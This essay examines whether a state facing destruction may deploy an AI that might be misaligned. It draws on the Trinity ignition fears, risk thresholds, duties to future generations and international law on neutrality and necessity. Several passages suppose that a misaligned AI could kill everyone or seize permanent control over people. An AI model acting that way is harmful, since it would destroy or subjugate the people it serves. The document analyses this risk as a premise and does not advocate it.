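The closest precedent is the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, recalled that Edward Teller raised the possibility at a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Teller wondered whether the bomb's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to fuse the nitrogen around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

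Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took this to Arthur Compton, his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe did calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller was convinced very quickly, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned. Nautilus dates Oppenheimer's visit to July 1943, but Bethe's date fits better with a discussion that began in Berkeley before Los Alamos opened.

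Compton's remark that Nazi slavery would be better than ending mankind comes from his memoir, published in 1956, 14 years after the conversation. It describes how he felt on first hearing of the danger. He and Oppenheimer still decided to continue the project while their colleagues worked out the risk.

The evidence for the limit of three in a million is weaker. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton told her he would have stopped if the risk had been higher, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his memoir almost word for word. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives the figure as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter.

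By contrast, Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, infers that Compton probably did say what the interview reported, because he never corrected Buck even though the article made him look as if he had gambled with the human race. That is reasonable, but Compton died in 1962, only three years after the article appeared. Kent also contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe thought Compton had made up the number on the spot and that it was far too large. Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced it.

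The surviving calculation is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough. The losses always exceeded the gains, so the fire would go out. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could produce them. Even then, the scattering of light by electrons, which Compton had discovered, would cool the air further.

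They nevertheless mentioned a distant chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and ended by calling further work highly desirable. Häggström quotes that ending as evidence that the people in charge went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in July 1945 without knowing it was safe. But the report is dated August 1946, 13 months after the test. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an unpublished report in 1943, so it is hard to say what caveats anyone read before Trinity.

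A letter written closer to the time is better evidence. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, the first atomic test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test sound riskier by comparison. Still, the letter is hard to reconcile with Bethe's later insistence that everything was absolutely clear before Trinity.

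In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. The oceans would need 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and even then igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

It would be a mistake to cite Hitler as a dictator who gave up a weapon for the sake of humanity. The evidence that he worried about a bomb setting the planet on fire is Speer's memoir, written long after the war. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't give him a final answer on whether a chain reaction might run on without stopping, and that Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Polborn treats this worry as one of the reasons Hitler didn't pursue the bomb. But according to Nautilus, the German physicists doubted that they could build one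 in time to affect the war, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also gives largely logistical reasons.

By the time of Trinity, Germany had surrendered, so the test couldn't save anybody from Nazi slavery. Walzer thought the scientists' own emergency had ended in November 1944, when they learned how little progress the Germans had made. The pressure over the date came from diplomacy. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered the test for 16 July despite a storm that threatened to drop radioactive rain on the surrounding area. If he postponed it, President Truman would begin talks with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam without knowing whether the bomb worked.

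While they waited, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the test would destroy the world. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Polborn quotes another physicist, who recalled Fermi saying that it would take a miracle to ignite the air and that he put the chance of a miracle at 10%. Groves was not amused at first. James Conant, a senior official on the project, had expected a much smaller flash, so when it came he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

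If Bethe was right, the physicists did not gamble with humanity, because they had already ruled out the danger. If anyone in charge still believed there was a small risk, they accepted it to keep to a schedule, after the enemy they had most feared was beaten. Either way, no nation facing destruction knowingly risked the world to save itself. The precedent is also a poor guide to AI, because Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate the energy entering and leaving a volume of air, while nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI's loyalty.

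### How much risk is acceptable

Kent was writing about particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued that the chance of this at a collider in New York was less than two in 100 million over ten years, and described that as a safe limit. Kent pointed out that, with six billion people then alive, the limit still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the limit with British rules on nuclear waste, under which a risk of killing perhaps five people is unacceptable if it is above one in a million per year. Extending that standard to the world's population gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, without counting anyone not yet born.

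Kent accepts that large benefits could justify a higher risk, and saving a nation from genocide is a larger benefit than a physics experiment is likely to bring. But he also points out that a limit on a risk is not an estimate of it, and someone told only that the risk is below some number should ask whether they would go ahead if it were exactly that number. The collider physicists had such a limit, and most of them thought the true risk was zero, whereas A's leader has no limit to start from.

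At the other extreme is Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2%, the risk of human extinction he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he says only that it "might be as high as 0.02". The figure is easy to confuse with his forecast, also about 2%, that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He gives a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he got his estimate by averaging his most worried friends' 50% with everyone else's 0.1%.

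| Limit | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths with 8.2 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kent's extension of nuclear waste rules | 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | 0.000008 per year |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | About 25,000 |
| Break-even for a 10% chance of saving 20 million people from genocide | 1 in 4,100 | 2 million |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | 164 million |

Aaronson was describing his own preferences, not proposing a rule for governments. Häggström's objection that repeated risks add up would apply to such a rule. If 35 leaders each took an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

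The risks might not be independent. If all 35 leaders used copies of the same AI, it might either have a flaw that would be fatal the first time anyone used it or have no such flaw. Surviving the first gamble would then be good evidence that the next was safe, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But the systems will probably differ, and even the same system may behave differently in a different war.

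A safer rule would limit the combined risk from all leaders' gambles. To keep that risk to 2% across 35 independent gambles, each leader would have to refuse any risk above about 0.058%, or one in 1,700. But to calculate that limit, A's leader would need to know how many other leaders will ever gamble, including some who haven't yet come to power.

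## What is owed to people not yet born

Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵ and the other limits alongside it leave out people not yet born. If the loss from extinction includes everyone who would have been born later, the collective downside may be far larger than 8.2 billion lives.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. At today's population, the first war would leave about 82 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. But Parfit was less concerned with the deaths of these people in the second war than with everything that could have followed if they had lived. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and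 Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

### How many lives

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, could inhabit Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. At q = 10%, the expected loss is 10¹⁵ lives. Häggström calculates that at q = one in a million it is still 10 billion, which is more than the number of people now alive.

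This multiplication assumes that nothing else would have killed everyone first. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, includes other extinction risks in the calculation. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in each century, it will complete four more centuries on average, so Bostrom's figure of a billion people per century gives only 4 billion future lives. A risk of 1% per century gives about 100 billion, and 0.1% gives about a trillion.

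Low birth rates may also reduce the number of future people. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which families worldwide settle at an average of 1.66 children. The population then shrinks, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

The table adds the 8.2 billion people alive today to each count.

| Future lives if nobody gambles | Expected loss at q = 10% | Expected loss at q = one in a million |
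| --- | --- | --- |
| Not counted | 820 million | 8,200 |
| 4 billion (20% risk per century) | 1.2 billion | 12,200 |
| 25 billion (low birth rates) | 3.3 billion | 33,200 |
| 100 billion (1% risk per century) | 11 billion | 108,000 |
| 1 trillion (0.1% risk per century) | 101 billion | 1 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom) | 10¹⁵ | 10 billion |

Counting future people might therefore multiply the loss by more than a million, or increase it by only half. The choice between these rows depends on guesses about the distant future that nobody can check. Thorstad accepts that birth rates could recover. If they do, and the world becomes very safe after a dangerous century or two, the larger counts become plausible again. The pessimistic rows also make the gamble by A's leader look less harmful, because the more likely humanity is to die out anyway, the fewer future lives the gamble puts at stake.

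Counting future people also doesn't necessarily lower the limit on acceptable risk. Suppose again that the AI offers a 10% chance of saving ten million people in A from a massacre. If we count only people now alive, the limit is one in 8,200. If we add Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives to the losses from extinction but add no future lives to the losses from the massacre, the limit falls to one in 10 billion. But the ten million, who are about 0.12% of the world's population, would have had descendants too. If their deaths made every later generation 0.12% smaller, the massacre would also prevent 0.12% of all future lives. The losses from extinction and from the massacre would then grow in the same proportion, and the limit would return to one in 8,200.

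Bostrom's assumptions rule this out, because he holds the population steady at what Earth can support, so other people's children would eventually make up the lost numbers. With falling birth rates, that might never happen. Thorstad cites work by Alexandrie and Eden suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could have a lasting effect on the number of future lives, within a factor of 10 to 100 of the effect of extinction. Anyone who counts humanity's future descendants therefore also has to count the descendants A's victims would have had.

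### Why some people distrust the multiplication

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and lower the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

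Each trade looked good, but together they exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value risky prospects has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a chance at a big enough prize, however tiny the chance. A timid theory sometimes rules out even a tiny extra risk, however much larger the prize becomes. A theory that is neither must deny that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

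Adding up expected lives without a ceiling is reckless, whether the lives are gained or lost. If we use Bostrom's count and ignore the victims' descendants, the sum implies that A's leader should let ten million people die rather than accept a one in 5 billion chance of extinction. Some of his other estimates include computer-simulated people across the universe and reach 10⁵⁸ lives, so even a one in 10³⁰ chance of extinction carries an expected loss of 10²⁸ lives. Nobody could make everyday decisions this way. Häggström thinks that whenever he crosses a street, his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is higher than one in 10³⁰, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

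In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This would permit everyday acts such as crossing the street, but someone has to decide which probabilities count as very small. A desperate leader would have a strong incentive to set the cutoff just above the risk posed by the AI. If the cutoff were one in a million, the leader could ignore an expected 8,200 deaths among people already alive.

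None of this helps a leader who faces a 10% risk, because 10% isn't a tiny probability.

### People who never exist

The sums in the table also assume that preventing a life is a loss comparable to ending one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Someone who never exists loses nothing, so only the top row of the table counts. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued along these lines in 1967 and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going.

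Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classifies views on human extinction by their explanation of what makes it bad. According to equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. If an AI killed everyone, that would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims, but humanity's absence afterward would not make it worse. If an AI instead used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last generation died peacefully in old age, nothing bad would have happened.

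On further-loss views, the absence of people after extinction is bad in itself. Parfit held such a view, as did the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres also describes pro-extinctionists, who think a world without people would be better than this one. Most of them, including the South African philosopher David Benatar, would still condemn killing people to bring about such a world.

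Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse as more people die, but these camps disagree about what happens when the last person dies. At that point, the badness levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view and falls on a pro-extinctionist view. Torres, who leans towards equivalence, adds that people who knew they were the last might suffer in ways that victims of other disasters don't, because they couldn't console themselves that their children or their work would outlive them.

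Not all further-loss views depend on counting lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and that the main difference seems to be whether others survive them. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons to care about this. One is to maximise the total number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable in itself, and the right response to something valuable is to sustain it. People who work to save a dying language usually value it in this second way.

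Frick's second reason makes extinction a special loss even if only 4 billion people would have followed. It also avoids the runaway sums, because the value of humanity doesn't have to double whenever the number of future people does. But it gives no obvious way to weigh that value against ten million lives in A, and a leader could claim that A's culture deserves saving for the same reason.

The contractualist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives future people even less weight. She considers four objections to extinction: it would stop people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the objections about existing people, because only existing people would be in a position to reject a principle that allowed extinction. Other philosophers have replied that nothing in contractualism rules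 out claims by possible people. If Finneron-Burns is right, though, appealing to future people can't fix the weakness that appeared when contractualists compared one complaint with another, and on the ex ante view the limit in the massacre example stays at 3.3%.

Torres warns that people who agree about preventing "human extinction" may mean different things by it. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include an AI. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological. A's leader might therefore argue that a misaligned AI would be humanity's heir. Even if that were true, it wouldn't help the 8.2 billion people the AI had killed. And anyone who can't vouch for the AI's loyalty probably doesn't know whether its existence has any moral value.

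### People who live under the AI

Human extinction would leave nobody to complain. But if the AI took permanent control and let people live, billions might grow up with no power over their own lives, and they would seem to have a straightforward complaint against the leader whose gamble caused their situation.

Complaints like theirs face a difficulty that Parfit found and philosophers call the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. An AI that took over the world would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so within a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without the gamble. A woman born in 2150 might have food, friends and decent health, but live where the AI puts her and be unable to change anything important. If her life is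 worth living, the gamble hasn't made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born.

That conclusion doesn't apply to people who are already alive. About two billion children would have existed with or without the gamble, and they could spend 70 years under the AI's control. The problem also doesn't arise for people born later whose lives are so bad that they would have been better off never existing.

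The most convincing reply for the woman in 2150 is that she can have a complaint without being worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for money, to have a child and hand it over as a slave. They would not have had the child otherwise. Even if the child's life is worth living, the couple have done something terrible to the child, who had a right not to be a slave. A's leader is in a similar position, having helped to create people whose freedom somebody else will take. The comparison isn't perfect, since the couple knew the child would be enslaved, whereas the leader only risked people losing their freedom.

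Parfit gave up the idea that a bad outcome must be bad for someone. He thought that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. By this rule, a future of subjugated people is worse than one in which the same number of other people live better lives, even if none of the subjugated people can complain. But the rule applies only when both futures have the same number of people, and an AI might keep far fewer alive, or far more.

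The non-identity problem also weakens one of the leader's arguments. A leader who says "I did this for our great-grandchildren" claims to have spared them life under B. But if B wins, different great-grandchildren will be born, and those whose lives are worth living won't be worse off. The leader can't use the non-identity problem to dismiss the people born under the AI and then ignore it when speaking for A's descendants.

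### What the law gives future people

No global treaty gives people not yet born a right to sue. In February 2023 a group of legal and human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which set out how they think existing human rights law protects future people. Under the Principles, states should prevent serious threats to those people's rights. The Principles aren't binding, because experts can't make law for states, though a court may find them persuasive.

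The experts also made clear that the Principles give embryos and fetuses no right to be born. The Principles therefore offer more to people who would live under an AI's control than to people who would never exist because of an extinction.

Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of people who don't yet exist. The promise is a political commitment that nobody can enforce in court, though breaking it can embarrass a government.

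Judges have gone further in some national cases, mostly about the environment. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. The constitution gave Filipinos a right to a healthy environment, and the court thought each generation had a responsibility to preserve it for the next. But the court ruled only that the case could go ahead, and it didn't cancel any licences. The children could also have sued just for themselves, so suing on behalf of the unborn may have added little to their case.

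The German Federal Constitutional Court based its decision in *Neubauer* (2021) entirely on the rights of living people. Young activists had challenged a climate law that set yearly emission limits only until 2030. The court found that the law would let Germany use up so much of its remaining carbon allowance by then that later cuts could drastically restrict the activists' freedom. It told parliament to plan further ahead, and parliament tightened the law within months. The court agreed that the constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but held that people not yet born have no individual rights they can assert in court.

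A young citizen of A could use that argument, since an AI that took permanent control would restrict everyone's later freedom far more than emission cuts would. Citizens of C would find it harder, because the court in *Neubauer* also considered claims from complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal and found that Germany had not violated their rights. Each ruling binds only authorities in its own country. A court would also have to act within the few weeks before A's leader turned on the AI.

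At the International Court of Justice, Judge Shahabuddeen wrote about war against future generations in 1996, and the court's 2025 climate opinion treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' duties. Future people still can't bring a case there, because only states can.

### The case against the gamble without them

Even if we ignore future people, a 10% chance of victory can't make up for a 10% chance of extinction unless B was about to kill everyone. The objection that nobody asked C's citizens doesn't depend on future people either.

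Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, goes too far as a guide to policy. It would let governments demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for small reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters wouldn't accept. Häggström has come to see the argument from future lives as an "impractical detour", because an AI might kill us and our families within a few years.

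Appealing to future lives may also put off people who would otherwise oppose the gamble. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the usual case for preventing extinction depends on moral views that most people don't share, such as the view that the best world has the most total wellbeing. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge acts by their results. In surveys of the public, answers about extinction depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. An unpopular theory may still be true, but a neutral state trying to rally other states against the gamble would do better to start with the risk to those states' own citizens.

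On the other side, the forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* reasonably argues that AI safety probably deserves strong priority only if we care to some extent about people who don't exist yet. But the post is about priorities. A donor with $5,000 has to ask whether the money will do more good if spent on AI safety or on malaria nets, and the number of future lives could easily change the answer. A's leader is deciding whether to put other people in danger, and doing so can be wrong even if preventing it is not the world's most urgent task.

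Counting future people could still change whether the gamble is worth taking when the risk is small. Suppose A's scientists could somehow show that the chance of extinction was only one in 100,000, and the AI had a 10% chance of saving ten million people. Counting only people now alive, the gamble would save a million lives in expectation and lose 82,000. With 25 billion future lives included, the expected loss rises to 332,000, which is still less than the gain. With Bostrom's count, it is 100 billion. People who agree that future lives matter as much as present ones could therefore disagree about this gamble because they expect different birth rates.

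## What international law allows a state fighting for survival to do to neutral states

C's government has legal rights against A as well as moral objections to the gamble. The oldest of these rights come from the law of neutrality, which governs how states at war and states that stay out of it must treat each other. Under the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, neutral territory is "inviolable", so A may not march troops through C, bomb it or set up a military radio station there. C must apply the same restrictions to both sides and stop either from using its territory for the war.

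A neutral state must still tolerate considerable interference and economic harm from a war. A warring state's warships may stop its merchant ships, search them for military supplies and turn them away from a blockaded port. If a nearby war doubles the price of bread in a neutral state, that alone does not violate its neutrality.

Some of the 1907 rules are hard to apply to AI. Under them, C doesn't have to stop A from sending messages over C's telegraph cables, so A could perhaps route a cyberattack on B through C's internet cables without breaking the rules. But an AI that broke into C's data centres and ran the war from there would be much more like the forbidden radio station. Lawyers still disagree about the cases in between.

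### Neutral ships in 1917

In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the German naval staff, calculated that submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month. Germany was holding its ground in France, but the British blockade was starving its cities, and its commanders expected to lose a long war. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor who had pleaded necessity over Belgium, feared that the campaign would bring the United States into the war, but he gave way in January.

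The law of the time allowed a warship to sink a merchant ship only in limited circumstances, and normally only after getting the people on board to safety. Holtzendorff's plan depended on ignoring this rule, even for neutral ships. He expected fear to keep at least two-fifths of neutral shipping away from Britain.

In April 1917 German submarines sank well over 800,000 tons of shipping, more than Germany's plan required, but Britain kept fighting and the United States declared war. Norway stayed neutral throughout the war but lost about half of its merchant fleet and about 2,000 sailors, some of them to mines.

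Germany defended the campaign as a reprisal for the British blockade, which it considered illegal. In 1930, an arbitration tribunal rejected a similar defence in the case of the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship that a German submarine sank in 1915, while Portugal was neutral. The tribunal held that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them. So even terrible crimes by B against A give A no right to retaliate by harming C.

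These rights did little to protect the sailors. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law in the Second World War by ordering neutral ships sunk without warning in zones Germany had declared. But it did not increase his sentence for breaking the rules of submarine warfare, partly because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships on sight.

### When the harm drifts across a border

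Unlike a torpedo, smoke from a burning city can reach neutral states without anyone aiming it at them. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how the world's food supply would change if a nuclear war set cities on fire and sent soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight and cool the Earth for years, reducing harvests and fish catches, including in countries far from the fighting.

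| Modelled war | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The 2.1 billion people in the middle row outnumber the combined population of India and Pakistan, so hundreds of millions of them must live in other countries. The totals may be much too high, because they assume that countries stop trading food and that a regional war would lift far more soot into the stratosphere than a 2018 study from the Los Alamos laboratory found.

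The famine's two causes also matter legally. C could plausibly blame the warring states for a harvest that failed because the sky darkened, but it would have a much weaker case against them over grain that another country refused to sell.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether international law ever permits the use of nuclear weapons. In a parallel case, the Pacific island state of Nauru had argued that neutrality protects a country from cross-border damage as fully as from an invading army. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a non-binding advisory opinion, the judges had "no doubt" that neutrality, "whatever its content", applies to every international armed conflict, whatever the weapons, but they did not decide whether it covers damage that drifts across a border.

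Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, complained that the Court had left the main question unanswered. On neutrality, he conceded that nobody knew of a case in which a state at war had been responsible for damage in neutral territory from lawful fighting elsewhere. He thought this proved little, because before nuclear weapons an army could hardly damage a neutral country without invading or bombing it. Fallout enters the country and makes people ill just as it does on the battlefield. He distinguished this from "remote economic or social consequences", such as higher bread prices in C.

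The judges had heard from Lijon Eknilang, who was a child on Rongelap in the Marshall Islands when fallout from a hydrogen bomb test covered the atoll in 1954. American physicists had underestimated the bomb's force. Eknilang described the illnesses and miscarriages that followed. The test showed the harm that drifting fallout could do, though it didn't breach neutrality because it happened in peacetime, in islands that the United States administered.

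Shahabuddeen was only one judge, but his view of neutrality seems right. If it were wrong, A would violate C's neutrality by firing one shell across the border but not by poisoning half the country with fallout. The gamble should raise less difficulty than fallout, because a misaligned AI that killed C's citizens would probably act inside C, through C's networks, factories or laboratories, and few lawyers would describe that as harm drifting across the border.

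### Seven votes to seven

Two paragraphs of the 1996 opinion would be especially useful to C. The International Court of Justice found that the destructive power of nuclear weapons cannot be contained in space or time, and that the weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem. Radiation could also damage future food supplies and cause genetic defects in later generations. The judges called it "imperative" to take these features into account when applying the law on self-defence and the law of war.

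The Court also found that using nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, because they seem "scarcely reconcilable" with its protections for civilians and soldiers. But it couldn't decide whether a state could lawfully use them to defend itself in extreme circumstances, when its "very survival" was in danger. Fourteen of the 15 judges took part, and they split seven to seven on this part of the opinion. The president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt it.

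The tie makes the Court look more evenly divided over nuclear weapons than it was, because the seven who voted no disagreed with one another. According to IPPNW (2023), a federation of doctors that campaigns against nuclear weapons, the judges were in effect ten to four in favour of general illegality. Three of the seven voted no because they wanted to condemn nuclear weapons with no exception for survival, and Shigeru Oda of Japan mainly thought that the Court shouldn't have taken the case. Only the American, British and French judges rejected general illegality itself. The count is fair, but it doesn't help C much with a state fighting for survival, because no majority agreed on an answer for that case.

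The Court also never defined the survival of a state. Japan surrendered in 1945 and was occupied for almost seven years, but the Japanese state never ceased to exist. The execution of a leader or the loss of a province doesn't threaten a state's survival either, so A's leader would have to show that B meant to annex A or destroy its people.

### Whose survival comes first

A's leader could treat the Court's indecision as permission. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Court's predecessor ruled that states may generally do what international law doesn't prohibit. The leader might argue that if the judges couldn't find a prohibition for a state facing destruction, none exists. Gilbert Guillaume, the French judge, reasoned in much the same way in 1996.

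Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, rejected this reading of the opinion, which his vote had carried. He insisted that the Court had not left "the door ajar" to the legality of nuclear weapons. In *Lotus*, he argued, the Court had treated conduct as permitted because it found no rule against it, while in 1996 the Court felt unable to say whether the conduct was permitted or prohibited. Bedjaoui accepted that a state's right to survive is fundamental, but he noted that a state using nuclear weapons to save itself could set off an escalation that endangered everyone. He wrote that it would be "quite foolhardy" to put a state's survival above the survival of mankind without hesitation.

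Bedjaoui's advice is close to the objection to the gamble, but because it includes the word "unhesitatingly," A's leader could claim to have followed it after hesitating for a week.

Shahabuddeen argued for a firmer rule, that sovereignty can't include a right to do something that could end all sovereignty. He reasoned that the UN Charter assumes mankind will continue, even though its drafters never wrote this down. If everyone died, there would be no states and therefore no international rights, so nobody needs to find a rule forbidding such an act. He compared the view that the act is allowed unless a rule forbids it to a story in Herodotus, in which King Cambyses of Persia asks his judges whether he may marry his sister. They find no law that allows it, but they do find one that allows the king to do whatever he likes.

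On this view A has no right to take the gamble, however desperate A is. But Shahabuddeen was arguing from the purpose of law as a whole, which a cautious court may be reluctant to do, and the majority didn't accept all of his reasoning. It held that a weapon needs no specific authorisation to be lawful, whereas he thought a state needed authorisation for an act that could annihilate mankind. He also didn't say how large the risk of annihilation must be before a state loses the right to act, because he thought every use of nuclear weapons carried enough risk.

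*Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (Fleischhauer, 1996) gave more weight to a state's survival. Fleischhauer thought that self-defence, humanitarian law and neutrality had equal rank, and that no rule settled which should prevail when they conflicted. A total ban on nuclear weapons would, in his view, in effect put neutrality and humanitarian law above self-defence. He also suggested that no legal system can demand "the suicide" of one of its subjects. In his view, using nuclear weapons could therefore be lawful as a last resort against an attack that threatened a state's existence, if the use was also proportionate. He called the margin for such use "extremely narrow".

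The argument about suicide supports A's right to fight on much better than it supports a right to endanger C. If international law can't require A to accept its own destruction, it presumably can't require C to accept destruction for A's sake either. Fleischhauer gave neutrality the same rank as self-defence, so he could hardly have thought that A's right simply cancels C's. A 2% chance of killing everyone is also hard to justify as proportionate, even in response to an attack that would destroy A.

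The remaining dissents show how far apart the judges were. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, the American judge Stephen Schwebel argued that fifty years of state practice supported the legality of nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, such as destroying a submarine far out at sea, away from civilians. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, Koroma stressed that the massive use of nuclear weapons could annihilate the human race, and thought that a court of law ought to be able to rule on such a weapon. A could cite Schwebel in support of a confined AI, such as one that aims air defences and has no connection to outside networks. His opinion gives less support to an AI with broad powers and internet access.

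### The plea of necessity

A's lawyers could instead admit that A had broken its obligations to C and claim that it had no choice. This is the plea of necessity, the nearest thing in law to Walzer's supreme emergency. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out when the plea is available. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles aren't a treaty, but courts generally treat this one as a statement of customary law. A would have to meet every one of these conditions:

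1. A grave and imminent peril threatened one of A's essential interests.
2. The gamble was the only way to protect that interest.
3. It did not seriously impair an essential interest of C, or of the international community as a whole.
4. The obligation that A broke doesn't rule out the plea.
5. A did not contribute to the situation.

The leading case on necessity concerns dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the river's wildlife, and it later pleaded necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but it ruled against Hungary because the dangers were too uncertain, Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and it had helped to cause the situation. The Court added that a state can't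 be the only judge of whether necessity justifies its actions.

If B's army is about to overrun A and massacre its people, the peril is grave and imminent by any standard. But Article 25 protects the essential interests of a state, so a leader's fear of execution doesn't count. The leader might instead invoke Article 24, on distress, which can excuse an act by someone with no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care, such as a pilot who enters foreign airspace to escape a storm. The defence fails if the act is "likely to create a comparable or greater peril". An act that exposes 8.2 billion people to a 2% risk of death creates a greater peril than the danger to one leader. A's lawyers might reply that a 2% risk makes catastrophe unlikely, but the act only has to be likely to create a peril, and a peril is itself a chance of harm.

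The gamble would also have to be the only way to save A. According to the Commission's commentary, the plea fails if the state had other lawful means, even if they were more expensive or less convenient. If B would accept a surrender and spare the population, A has another way to protect its people, though perhaps not its independence. It is also unclear whether using an AI that offers only a 10% chance of victory would qualify, because Article 25 sets no minimum chance of success. Hungary's case doesn't resolve this, since the ruling depended on whether the danger was certain rather than on whether the remedy would work.

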